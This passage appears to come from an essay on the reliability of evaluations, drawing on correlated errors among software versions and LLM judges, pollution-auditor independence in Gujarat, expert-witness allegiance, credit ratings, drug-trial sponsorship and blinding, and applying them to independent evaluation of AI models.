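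Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that unreliable sources are often wrong in the same direction every time. If a quarter of broken instruments are stuck on "positive" and the rest on "negative", a second reading from the same instrument adds nothing, so two positives from it have a ratio of only 2. Two positives from separate instruments still have a ratio of 4, so varied evidence is again stronger. AI evaluation is usually closer to this case, because a harness that loses a model's notes will probably lose them on every run. When Claveau allowed sources to be partly independent, the thesis still failed in some cases, but only if the sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable.

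Claveau and Grenier then found exceptions among sources that are probably reliable. Their abstract example fits a hacking test well. Suppose there is an even chance that a model can carry out serious attacks. A capable model succeeds at any one hard task a third of the time, and an incapable model 1% of the time. The grading program has a 75% chance of working and about an 8% chance of always reporting "success". Otherwise it always reports "failure".

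When the program reports one success, the probability that the model is capable rises from 50% to 79%. If it then reports a success on a different task, the probability falls to 67%. Even a capable model would complete both tasks only one time in nine, so two successes make it more likely that the program passes everything. That probability rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and to 67% after the second.

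The table extends the example with the same model and numbers, and gives the probability that the model is capable after two reports of success.

| | Second report is on the same attempt | Second report is on a different task |
|---|---|---|
| Same grader | 79% | 67% |
| Separate grader with independent faults | 94% | 93% |

Here a separate grader adds far more than a separate task. Claveau and Grenier proved more generally that, in their model, two sources with fully independent reliability always confirm a hypothesis more strongly than one source used twice. Testing a second consequence of the hypothesis can backfire if a positive result is rare even when the hypothesis is true. This is often the case in tests of dangerous capabilities, where success at a hard attack is strong evidence of the capability but failure is only weak evidence against it.

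The exceptions cover 28% of the model's possible settings when the sources share their reliability and 18% when they don't. These figures don't measure how often exceptions occur in practice, since real cases aren't spread evenly over the settings. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb.

### Separate programmers with the same faults

Software engineers once hoped that people working separately would make independent errors. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, all the programs run at once, and the system uses the majority result. If two programs each fail once in a thousand cases and their failures are independent, both will fail once in a million cases.

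Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

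Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, this would have happened on only about 127 tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

The shared faults were mostly subtle. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked for only one of these angles. Students from different universities still shared faults, and the student with the most relevant professional experience made several of them.

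Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also suggested that testing catches individual slips more easily than shared misunderstandings. If that is right, an evaluator's own checks will tend to remove the errors that other evaluators would not have made and leave the shared ones.

The experiment used students and one short program, and the researchers did not conclude that extra versions are useless. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it with AI agents instead of students. The agents wrote 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests. In the million-test run, two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Taking the majority of three programs still cut the average number of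 failures from 387 to 131. The extra programs therefore helped, but far less than they would have with independent failures, which would have cut the average to less than one.

Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, although Knight and Leveson did not blame their own specification. Evaluators of AI systems also often work from the same text, the developer's definition of a dangerous capability. If that definition is vague about which networks a model must be able to break into, several evaluators may independently choose to test the easy ones.

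Independence is also very hard to show when errors are rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. If two programs each fail once in a million runs and their errors are independent, they should fail together once in a trillion runs, and nobody can run enough tests to check that.

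### Language models that make the same mistakes

Model judges from different companies may provide less varied evidence than expected, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a harder set with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

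Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Choosing judges from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that they will make different errors.

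Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two good models will agree often just by being right:

**similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Suppose two models each get 80% of questions right, and each question has four wrong options. By chance they would agree on 65% of the questions: 64% where both are right and 1% where both pick the same wrong option. If they actually agree on 79%, they exceed chance by 14 points out of a possible 35, so their similarity is 0.4. The full measure also uses the probability a model gives to each option. By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

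These results may exaggerate how much models have in common. Jo, Garg and Raghavan point out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that models can fail together because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are hard, and two models each get 5% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones wrong. Even if their errors are otherwise independent, they will have a correlation of about 0.25. When Jo and colleagues reanalysed the data Kim's team used and allowed for difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases it turned slightly negative.

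But Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard, and the method will hide the blind spot it is meant to find. In a second analysis, OpenAI's models did not seem correlated on their own, but they did once models from other companies were included. The analysis can't show which explanation is right.

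The reason two judges make the same errors matters little at first to someone deciding how far to trust their agreement, but it matters more for choosing a remedy. If the questions are hard for every model, switching to another company's judge won't help, and the evaluator may need human experts or a check that doesn't depend on judgment.

### Panels of model judges

Several 2026 studies calculated the effective number of judges in a panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check product data for online shops.

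| Study | Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges made from five small downloadable models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three leading models come from rival companies and were each right 91–93% of the time. But their errors are correlated, so when one is wrong, each of the others will also be wrong about 60% of the time, compared with about 8% if their errors were independent.

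Kohli and Hossain et al. both checked whether difficulty explains the shared errors. Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 people disagreed about each item, which does not rely on the models' own answers. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94% accuracy, but the real panel reached 72%. Difficulty explained only 7% of that gap, or 14% with a finer measure. Hossain et al. measured difficulty by the small models' errors, and the correlation among leading models barely changed. Both measures are imperfect because a question can be easy for people but hard for models, or hard only for the best models. Still, the two results make it less likely that difficulty alone explains the shared errors.

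All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong, meaning they disagreed with most of the 100 people, on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect less than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent votes would justify near certainty. About half of the unanimous mistakes came from seeing contradictions where people did not, so the models may partly have been judging contradiction more strictly than people did.

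Average correlation can also understate the risk that every judge is wrong at once, an error that a panel cannot detect. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on two sets of questions and found that all 15 were wrong on about 3% of each set, far more often than their average correlation implied. The estimate rests on only 22 questions.

Adding a source whose errors have a low correlation with the others' can still lower accuracy if that source makes too many errors. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the effective number rose to 3.8, but the majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. The small models made different mistakes partly because they made many more of them. On a set of 300 safety comparisons, the mixed panel was right more often (71% compared with 68%),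 but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Panels do sometimes help. The *SynthAVE* panel beat every judge in it, though Kohli's was no better than its best member. Clever ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap Kohli found. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges against a small set of cases with trusted answers. This lets an evaluator see which mistakes the judges share, which agreement among them cannot reveal.

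### Judges that favour their own or similar models

Shared errors can also inflate a judge's scores, because a judge tends to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. The judges underestimated stronger models, because they could not recognise correct answers to questions they would have got wrong.

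Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. After adjusting for the models' actual accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct. When the same questions were multiple-choice, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

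It is less clear how much judges favour their own work in particular. A judge may choose its own wrong answer only because the question is hard and it can't tell which answer is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers an equally poor one from a similar model. According to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), only about half of the reported cases of self-preference remained after one correction for this kind of uncertainty. It also cites a study of 20 judges comparing answers of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own and nine favoured the other model's.

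Hiding which model wrote an answer doesn't reliably stop AI judges from favouring their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and hiding which model had written it removed only about 8% of the bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of requirements for a story, which carry no writing style. Without labels, they didn't favour their own choices. With labels, they gave higher scores to anything labelled as their own and lower scores to anything labelled as another's, even when the label was false. These results suggest that judges respond both to labels and to something in the text itself, so hiding the labels removes only part of the bias.

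The effect also appears in safety work. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. After adjusting for how strict each judge was and how good each model's responses were, judges were somewhat less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own model family. An evaluator can avoid the most obvious conflict by not using a developer's model to judge that developer's systems. But a rival's model may still make the same important mistakes as the developer's. If so, a low rate of reported harm from both judges would be weaker evidence than it seems.

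## Whether separating evaluators from the money changes their findings

Human evaluators often have ties to the people they assess, most obviously financial ones. Many proposals for outside evaluation of AI would stop developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators. AI evaluation is too new to have a long record on this question, but auditors, expert witnesses, credit rating agencies and drug researchers have for decades worked for clients with a stake in their findings, and researchers have measured the effect. The best evidence comes from a trial that stopped factories from choosing and paying their own pollution auditors.

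### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must send the regulator an audit every year. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system for two years with the regulator's help. Of 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, a random 233 got the new system and 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

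- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per audit, about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

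Near the end of the trial, the engineers also rechecked a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors or telling the regulator what they found. The researchers could then compare two measurements of the same pollutant at the same place. Their estimates imply these figures:

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
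| According to the engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The false readings also tended to fall just below the limit. For soot and dust, 73% of the auditors' readings under the old system were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. A factory that narrowly complies probably attracts less attention than one that looks suspiciously clean, and an auditor can invent a reading just below the limit without measuring anything.

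The change made the audits much more useful as evidence. For simplicity, we can assume that auditors never reported a legal reading as illegal. Under the old system, they passed about 65% of the readings that were really over the limit (28.8 out of 44.3), so a report of compliance had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. Under the new system, they passed about 14% (5.4 out of 38.5), which gives a ratio of about 7. A regulator who thought a reading was equally likely to be legal or illegal should have put the probability that it was legal at 61% after a favourable audit under the old system, and at 88% under the new one.

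Factories may have caused some of the gap between auditors and engineers without any dishonesty by the auditors. They knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters harder that day, but they didn't know when the engineers would come. This was true under both systems, though, so it can't easily explain why the gap was so much smaller under the new one. The comparison also leaves out the factories that sent in no audit in a given year, about 30% of the total. The two groups had similar rates of missing audits, and adjusting for the kinds of factories that didn't report barely changed the results on compliance.

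About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 0.02 to 0.40, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if a few extreme readings are capped. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

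The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases where inspectors found a factory less than 50% over the limit, compared with more than 70% of cases where they found one more than ten times over. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to punish what they revealed.

### How much of this was due to independence

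The trial shows that the whole package worked, but not how much of the effect came from separating auditors from the factories' money. It had too few factories to test each part separately, and the engineers rechecked readings from the start, so the auditors were never financially independent without also having their work checked.

Some of the evidence suggests that parts of the new system other than independence changed what auditors reported. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to that reported under the old one. Auditors had already been assigned at random and paid centrally for a year, so their independence can't explain the increase. But the researchers introduced the bonus everywhere at once instead of at randomly chosen factories, so something else might have changed at the same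 time.

There is also tentative evidence that the rechecks had an effect of their own. Among audit firms that worked under both systems, those with a recently rechecked reading became more accurate in the final season at factories under the old system, where the client still chose and paid them. If this is right, the fear of getting caught can make auditors more honest even when their financial interest stays the same.

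The trial rules out the explanation that the new system merely attracted better auditors, because the same firms reported 18 percentage points fewer readings as legal under the new system than under the old one. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the change either. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees per audit, less than it cost to take the required samples. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the new fee added only 21,000 to its income.

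They argue that the parts of the reform depended on one another. If a central fund pays auditors but factories still choose them, an auditor has reason to build a reputation for leniency. If someone assigns the auditors but nobody checks their work, a factory can secretly pay for a good report. This is plausible, and it suggests that copying only the central fund might achieve much less than the trial did.

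The trial provides little evidence about confirmation bias, in which honest evaluators see what they expect. The low price of audits suggests that many auditors were not taking all the samples they reported. They could make up the numbers, so they didn't need to misread ambiguous evidence.

### Experts who learn which side hired them

Expert witnesses are a better test of honest bias. Field studies have found that experts tend to give opinions that suit the side that hired them. But lawyers can look for experts who already agree with them, so, as *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out, these studies can't explain why the experts are partial. Researchers can find out why by randomly assigning experts to sides in an experiment.

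For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) deceived 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. The experts had accepted free training and agreed in return to do paid work on what they thought was a large legal case. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, each met a lawyer for about 15 minutes. He told half of them he was working for the prosecution and the other half the defence. Everyone then scored the same three sex offenders from their case files, and some scored a fourth. Only four of the 108 guessed that they were being deceived.

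The experts used two standard tools, a checklist of psychopathic traits and a measure of the risk that a sex offender will offend again. On the checklist, where a score of 30 or more is commonly treated as a warning sign, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the offenders about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The researchers also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if they were opposing each other in court. In 29% of these pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher, whereas ordinary measurement error would produce a gap that large in that direction less than 3% of the time.

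The largest difference between the two groups was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference. The effect was smaller on the second tool, which leaves less to the expert's judgment.

This is strong evidence that being on a side can change people's findings within hours, without a long relationship or any hope of future work. Both groups received the same fee, so the difference can't be due to one side paying more. But the lawyer gave each group a short talk tailored to its side, so the experiment can't separate the effect of loyalty from that of a hint about the expected answer. It also had no neutral group, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both.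 The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not every expert showed the bias.

Later results are more mixed. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case and told each of them that the defence, the alleged victim's side or the court had hired them. The groups did not differ significantly in how credible they found the child's statement, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against it than those working for the alleged victim's side. The study was smaller than planned and most participants were not practising experts, so it might have missed a modest effect on the ratings. Otzipka and Volbert also describe an earlier study that created this kind of bias with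 letters from the two sides, and another that tried the same thing and failed.

Half of their participants were told to use a structured method borrowed from intelligence analysts. They listed the rival explanations in a grid, marked how well each piece of evidence fitted each one, and favoured the explanation with the least evidence against it. This made no significant difference to the ratings or to the evidence people emphasised, which suggests that a more elaborate procedure is a poor substitute for removing the allegiance. The result doesn't show that considering alternatives is useless, because the other half used the standard German approach, which already requires experts to consider them.

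People who are biased in this way may not know it. When Murrie and his colleagues sent the experts their scores, the experts tended to think that other kinds of people were vulnerable. Those in public jobs blamed private practitioners, and older experts blamed younger ones. This fits *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002), which Duflo and colleagues summarise as saying that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If that is right, threatening to punish dishonesty will do little to reduce bias among honest auditors.

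The Gujarat trial doesn't settle whether Bazerman and his colleagues are right. The same audit firms became much more accurate when their incentives changed, which shows that their earlier errors weren't inevitable. But random assignment also loosened the firms' ties to clients, and many of the earlier errors were probably deliberate.

Evaluators can have a stake in the result even without a client. *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (2008) looked at studies of three tools for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, including the second tool in Murrie's experiment. In studies by the people who invented the tools, the correlation between predictions and reoffending was 0.37, compared with 0.28 in studies by independent researchers. The inventors may have been biased, or they may have used their tools more skilfully.

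### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, show what can happen when the payer changes but the evaluators stay the same. Investors used to pay the agencies for ratings. In 1970, Moody's started charging the companies that issue bonds instead, and its rival S&P did the same in July 1974.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this gap as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. This saved issuers about $51,000 a year in interest, in 1974 dollars.

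S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. This is a good reason to think the fees mattered, because a general loosening of S&P's standards would have raised the ratings of other bonds too. Still, this was one change at one agency, and the comparison shows that S&P became more generous, not that its new ratings were wrong. S&P might have been too harsh before, and the benchmark was another agency that issuers were already paying.

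*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) compared the ratings with what later happened to the companies and reached a quite different conclusion. Agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting default after the change, and their more optimistic ratings predicted higher future profits. The suggested reason is that a company shares more private information with an agency it has a contract with.

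Both findings could be true, since an agency can become more generous and better informed at the same time. This resembles the earlier hacking example, where good tools outweighed the developer's bias. If ending the financial tie also cuts off the information, independence can make an assessment less accurate.

Changing who pays may also replace one interest with another. Investors who pay for a rating may already have a financial stake in the result. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned towards their client's position, although they leaned less when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. A funder who is worried about AI could similarly influence an evaluator who takes no money from developers.

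### Drug trials sponsored by the manufacturer

Medicine has by far the most data. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviews 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

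Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as studies with other funding to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 of 100 studies with other funding had favourable results, about 76 of 100 sponsored studies would. The sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, though the reviewers rated the evidence for this as low quality.

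Sloppy methods do not seem to be the reason. The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies in most of the standard signs of poor design. The sponsored studies did better at blinding, which means hiding from patients and researchers which treatment each patient gets. The reviewers concluded that industry bias enters in ways that the usual checks don't catch. A company could, for example, run a careful trial that compares its drug with a weak competitor. An AI developer can likewise run a sound test on tasks that its model was always likely to fail.

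But these are comparisons between different studies, and nobody assigned the funding at random. A company paying for a large trial will prefer drugs it expects to succeed, so its studies would have more favourable results even if every researcher were unbiased. The reviewers also found that conclusions matched the results less often in sponsored studies (0.83 times as often as in others), which is harder to explain by the choice of drugs. This finding comes from only six papers, but it suggests that some researchers described their results more favourably than the data justified.

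The pattern is less clear in surgery. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counted eleven earlier studies of the question. Five found that sponsored trials had more positive results, and six did not. Only two of the eleven had searched for trials systematically, and neither found a link.

More recent drug data are consistent with funding having some effect on findings. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with a mixture of industry and other funding. Both figures are high partly because these were among the most cited trials, and researchers may cite successes more. Even so, the comparison suggests that trials with some non-industry funding favour the sponsor's product somewhat less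 often.

### Disclosing the conflict or rotating the evaluator

Separating evaluators from the money is difficult, so people often propose disclosing the payments instead. Readers seem to take some account of such ties. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies that had been with a rating agency for longer got better ratings than similar companies but were no less likely to default. Investors apparently noticed, because they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest.

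A discount of this kind protects investors on average, but it doesn't identify which ratings are inflated, so a sound company with a long relationship is presumably penalised along with the others. Disclosure also leaves the evaluator's incentives and loyalties unchanged. Most published drug trials already declare who funded them, and sponsored trials still have more favourable results. Trials that are open about their methods don't seem to have fewer favourable results either. In the 2019–2022 data, 89% of industry-sponsored trials with a publicly available analysis plan favoured the sponsor, compared with 88% of those without one.

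In Gujarat, the conflict of interest was widely known, which led people to distrust the audits but didn't make the audits more accurate. Before the trial, regulators, auditors and factories all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator hardly looked at them as a result. That was reasonable, because the audits were evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, but it meant that a clean factory couldn't prove it was clean and a dirty one had little to fear from its audit.

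Another remedy is rotation, or replacing the evaluator after a fixed period. Mählmann's results give this some support. Companies benefited more from a long relationship with their rating agency if they had stronger reasons to manipulate what they told it or to pressure it. He thinks companies may learn over time how to game the ratings, and a new evaluator would make them start learning again.

Rotating auditors wasn't enough in Gujarat. Audit firms could already work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, yet auditors still falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. A new auditor has the same reason to please the factory as the old one if the factory chooses and pays both, and having to find new clients every three years may give auditors an even stronger reason to be known as lenient.

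Rotation also loses what evaluators have learned. Duflo and her colleagues suggest longer assignments where the work is complex, because a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books. An AI evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer's models and tools behave. It would probably be better to fix the length of the appointment in advance and have someone other than the developer decide whether to renew it, so that the evaluator can learn without having to please the developer.

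### What carries over to AI

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes something close to the first half of the Gujarat system. Leading AI companies would each contribute perhaps 0.05% of what they invest in general-purpose AI, or an estimated $10–50 million each. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period.

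The evidence supports having the fund choose the evaluator as well as pay for the evaluation. If developers still chose, an evaluator that wanted more work would have the same incentive as the auditors in Gujarat. But a common fund would not remove every conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie point out that many people with the skills to assess AI come from AI companies and may still own shares in them or hope to work for them later. Evaluators such as METR would also still depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

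The random rechecks, which may have accounted for much of the effect, would be harder to copy in AI evaluation. The auditors and engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants with the same equipment and standard procedures, so a large and consistent gap between their results was good evidence of false reporting. AI evaluators have no agreed way to measure what a model can do. If one team finds that a model can carry out 40% of a set of attacks and another team with a better harness finds 60%, the first team may still have been honest and careful. Giving both teams the same harness would bring back the problem of shared errors.

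An accuracy bonus could do harm. The Gujarat bonus rewarded auditors for reporting results close to the engineers' results, which worked because the engineers were usually right. An AI evaluator paid on the same basis would earn the most by guessing which methods the second team would use and copying them. The evaluator and the second team would agree more often, but their errors would be less independent. Rechecks would be safer for questions with a clear answer, such as whether the evaluator ran all the tests it reported, left out any runs or misquoted a score.

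Gujarat also had dozens of certified audit firms and hundreds of factories, so an auditor who lost one client could find another, and random assignment was easy. Only a few developers build the most capable AI models, and few organisations are able to test them, so the same developers and evaluators will deal with each other repeatedly, whoever pays. The dirtiest factories in Gujarat reduced their pollution because the regulator could cut off their electricity. A more honest evaluation of an AI model will have less effect if nobody has the power to act on it.

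The experiment on expert witnesses is probably closer to the usual problem in AI evaluation than the Gujarat trial, because an evaluator who grades an ambiguous transcript has to use judgment and may sincerely believe in the result. Murrie's experts got the same fee from the same source whichever side they thought they were on, but 15 minutes with a lawyer still moved their scores. A friendly briefing from the developer could similarly influence an evaluator, even one chosen and paid by a common fund.

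## Whether hiding the expected answer changes evaluators' findings

The experts in Murrie's experiment could favour their side only because they knew which side it was. Similarly, an evaluator who doesn't know what result people expect can't favour it, whoever pays for the work. A developer can hide the expected result from its own staff as well as from outsiders. Forensic scientists, medical researchers and physicists have tried this, and AI researchers have recently started to.

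### Fingerprint examiners and their own past cases

After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, the FBI matched a fingerprint from the investigation to an innocent man. Other experts inside and outside the FBI verified the match, and he was arrested before anyone discovered the mistake. If those experts knew the first examiner's conclusion, as verifiers usually do, their agreement added little evidence that the match was correct.

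In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) used this case to test five working examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. The examiners had agreed to be tested without notice at some point in the following year. A colleague showed each of them a pair of prints, said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched, and asked whether the prints matched. Each pair was actually one that the same examiner had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. The examiners could take as much time as they wanted and were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints.

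Only one of the five called the prints a match again. Three said they definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the experiment, had confirmed that all five pairs matched.

Dror and colleagues had no comparison group of examiners who re-examined their old cases without the misleading story. Some would have changed their minds anyway. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite a study in which examiners who saw the same prints twice reached different conclusions about 10% of the time. At that rate, the chance that at least four out of five would change their minds is about 1 in 2,000, so the story almost certainly had an effect. But five examiners are too few to show how large the effect usually is, and few evaluators are told, as these examiners were, that a particular answer is a notorious mistake. In earlier experiments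 by Dror's group, emotional background information influenced students when the prints were unclear but made little difference when they were clear.

The examiners may have been reasonable, because an FBI admission that two prints don't match is good evidence that they don't. But their job was to say what the prints showed, and an answer that also draws on other evidence can mislead whoever receives it.

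Suppose a regulator starts at even odds on whether a model is below a danger threshold. The developer's test favours "below" by 3 to 1, an outside evaluator's test favours it by 2 to 1, and their errors are independent. Together, the tests should put the odds at 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. If the evaluator has read the developer's result and takes it into account, it will correctly conclude that the odds are 6 to 1 and report that figure. A regulator who mistakes this for separate evidence will multiply it by the developer's 3 to 1, counting the developer's test twice and reaching 18 to 1, or 95%.

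### Judging first and learning the context later

Sequential unmasking is a procedure that forensic scientists use to prevent this. It controls the order in which examiners get information:

1. Someone else sorts the case file into what the examiner needs for the comparison and what only suggests an answer, such as a confession.
2. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene alone and records which features are visible and how clear they are.
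3. The examiner receives the suspect's print, compares the two, and records a conclusion and a level of confidence.
4. The examiner receives the rest of the file and may revise the conclusion, but has to explain why, and the first version stays on record.

The second step matters because an examiner who sees the suspect's print first may start to find its features in a smudge. The last step lets the examiner use the context, which can be helpful. In the experiments on model judges, a note predicting failure sometimes led a judge to evidence it had missed, such as the archived list of a director's favourite films. An examiner who gets the context late can still follow up such a lead, and readers can see what difference the context made.

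One weakness of the procedure is that examiners have a belief to defend once they have recorded a conclusion. Participants in Trouche's experiments rarely dropped their own wrong answers when they had to justify them. It may therefore be better for a second person to weigh the first examiner's record against the context. The person who sorts the file also has a lot of influence, because information that suggests an answer may also be needed for a competent examination.

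### Blinded and unblinded assessors in medicine

Medical researchers have much more data on whether hiding information changes findings. In many trials, an assessor decides whether each patient has recovered. A blinded assessor does this without knowing which treatment the patient had.

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) compared blinded and unblinded assessors' judgements of the same outcomes in 21 trials with 4,391 patients. The comparison used odds ratios, which here are the odds that treatment failed in the group given the new treatment divided by the odds in the comparison group. A lower ratio makes the new treatment look better. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratios were 0.64 times those of the blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), an exaggeration of 36%.

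The unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than the blinded assessors among patients who had the new treatment, compared with 18% fewer in the comparison group.

In a typical trial, reclassifying about 3% of the patients would have removed the bias. Suppose 100 people with leg ulcers get a new dressing and 100 get the usual one. Blinded assessors find 16 unhealed ulcers with the new dressing and 20 with the usual one, which gives an odds ratio of 0.76. If unblinded assessors call five of those 16 ulcers healed, the odds ratio falls to 0.49. The two sets of assessors would still agree on 195 of 200 patients, so a high rate of agreement between two graders doesn't show that bias is harmless.

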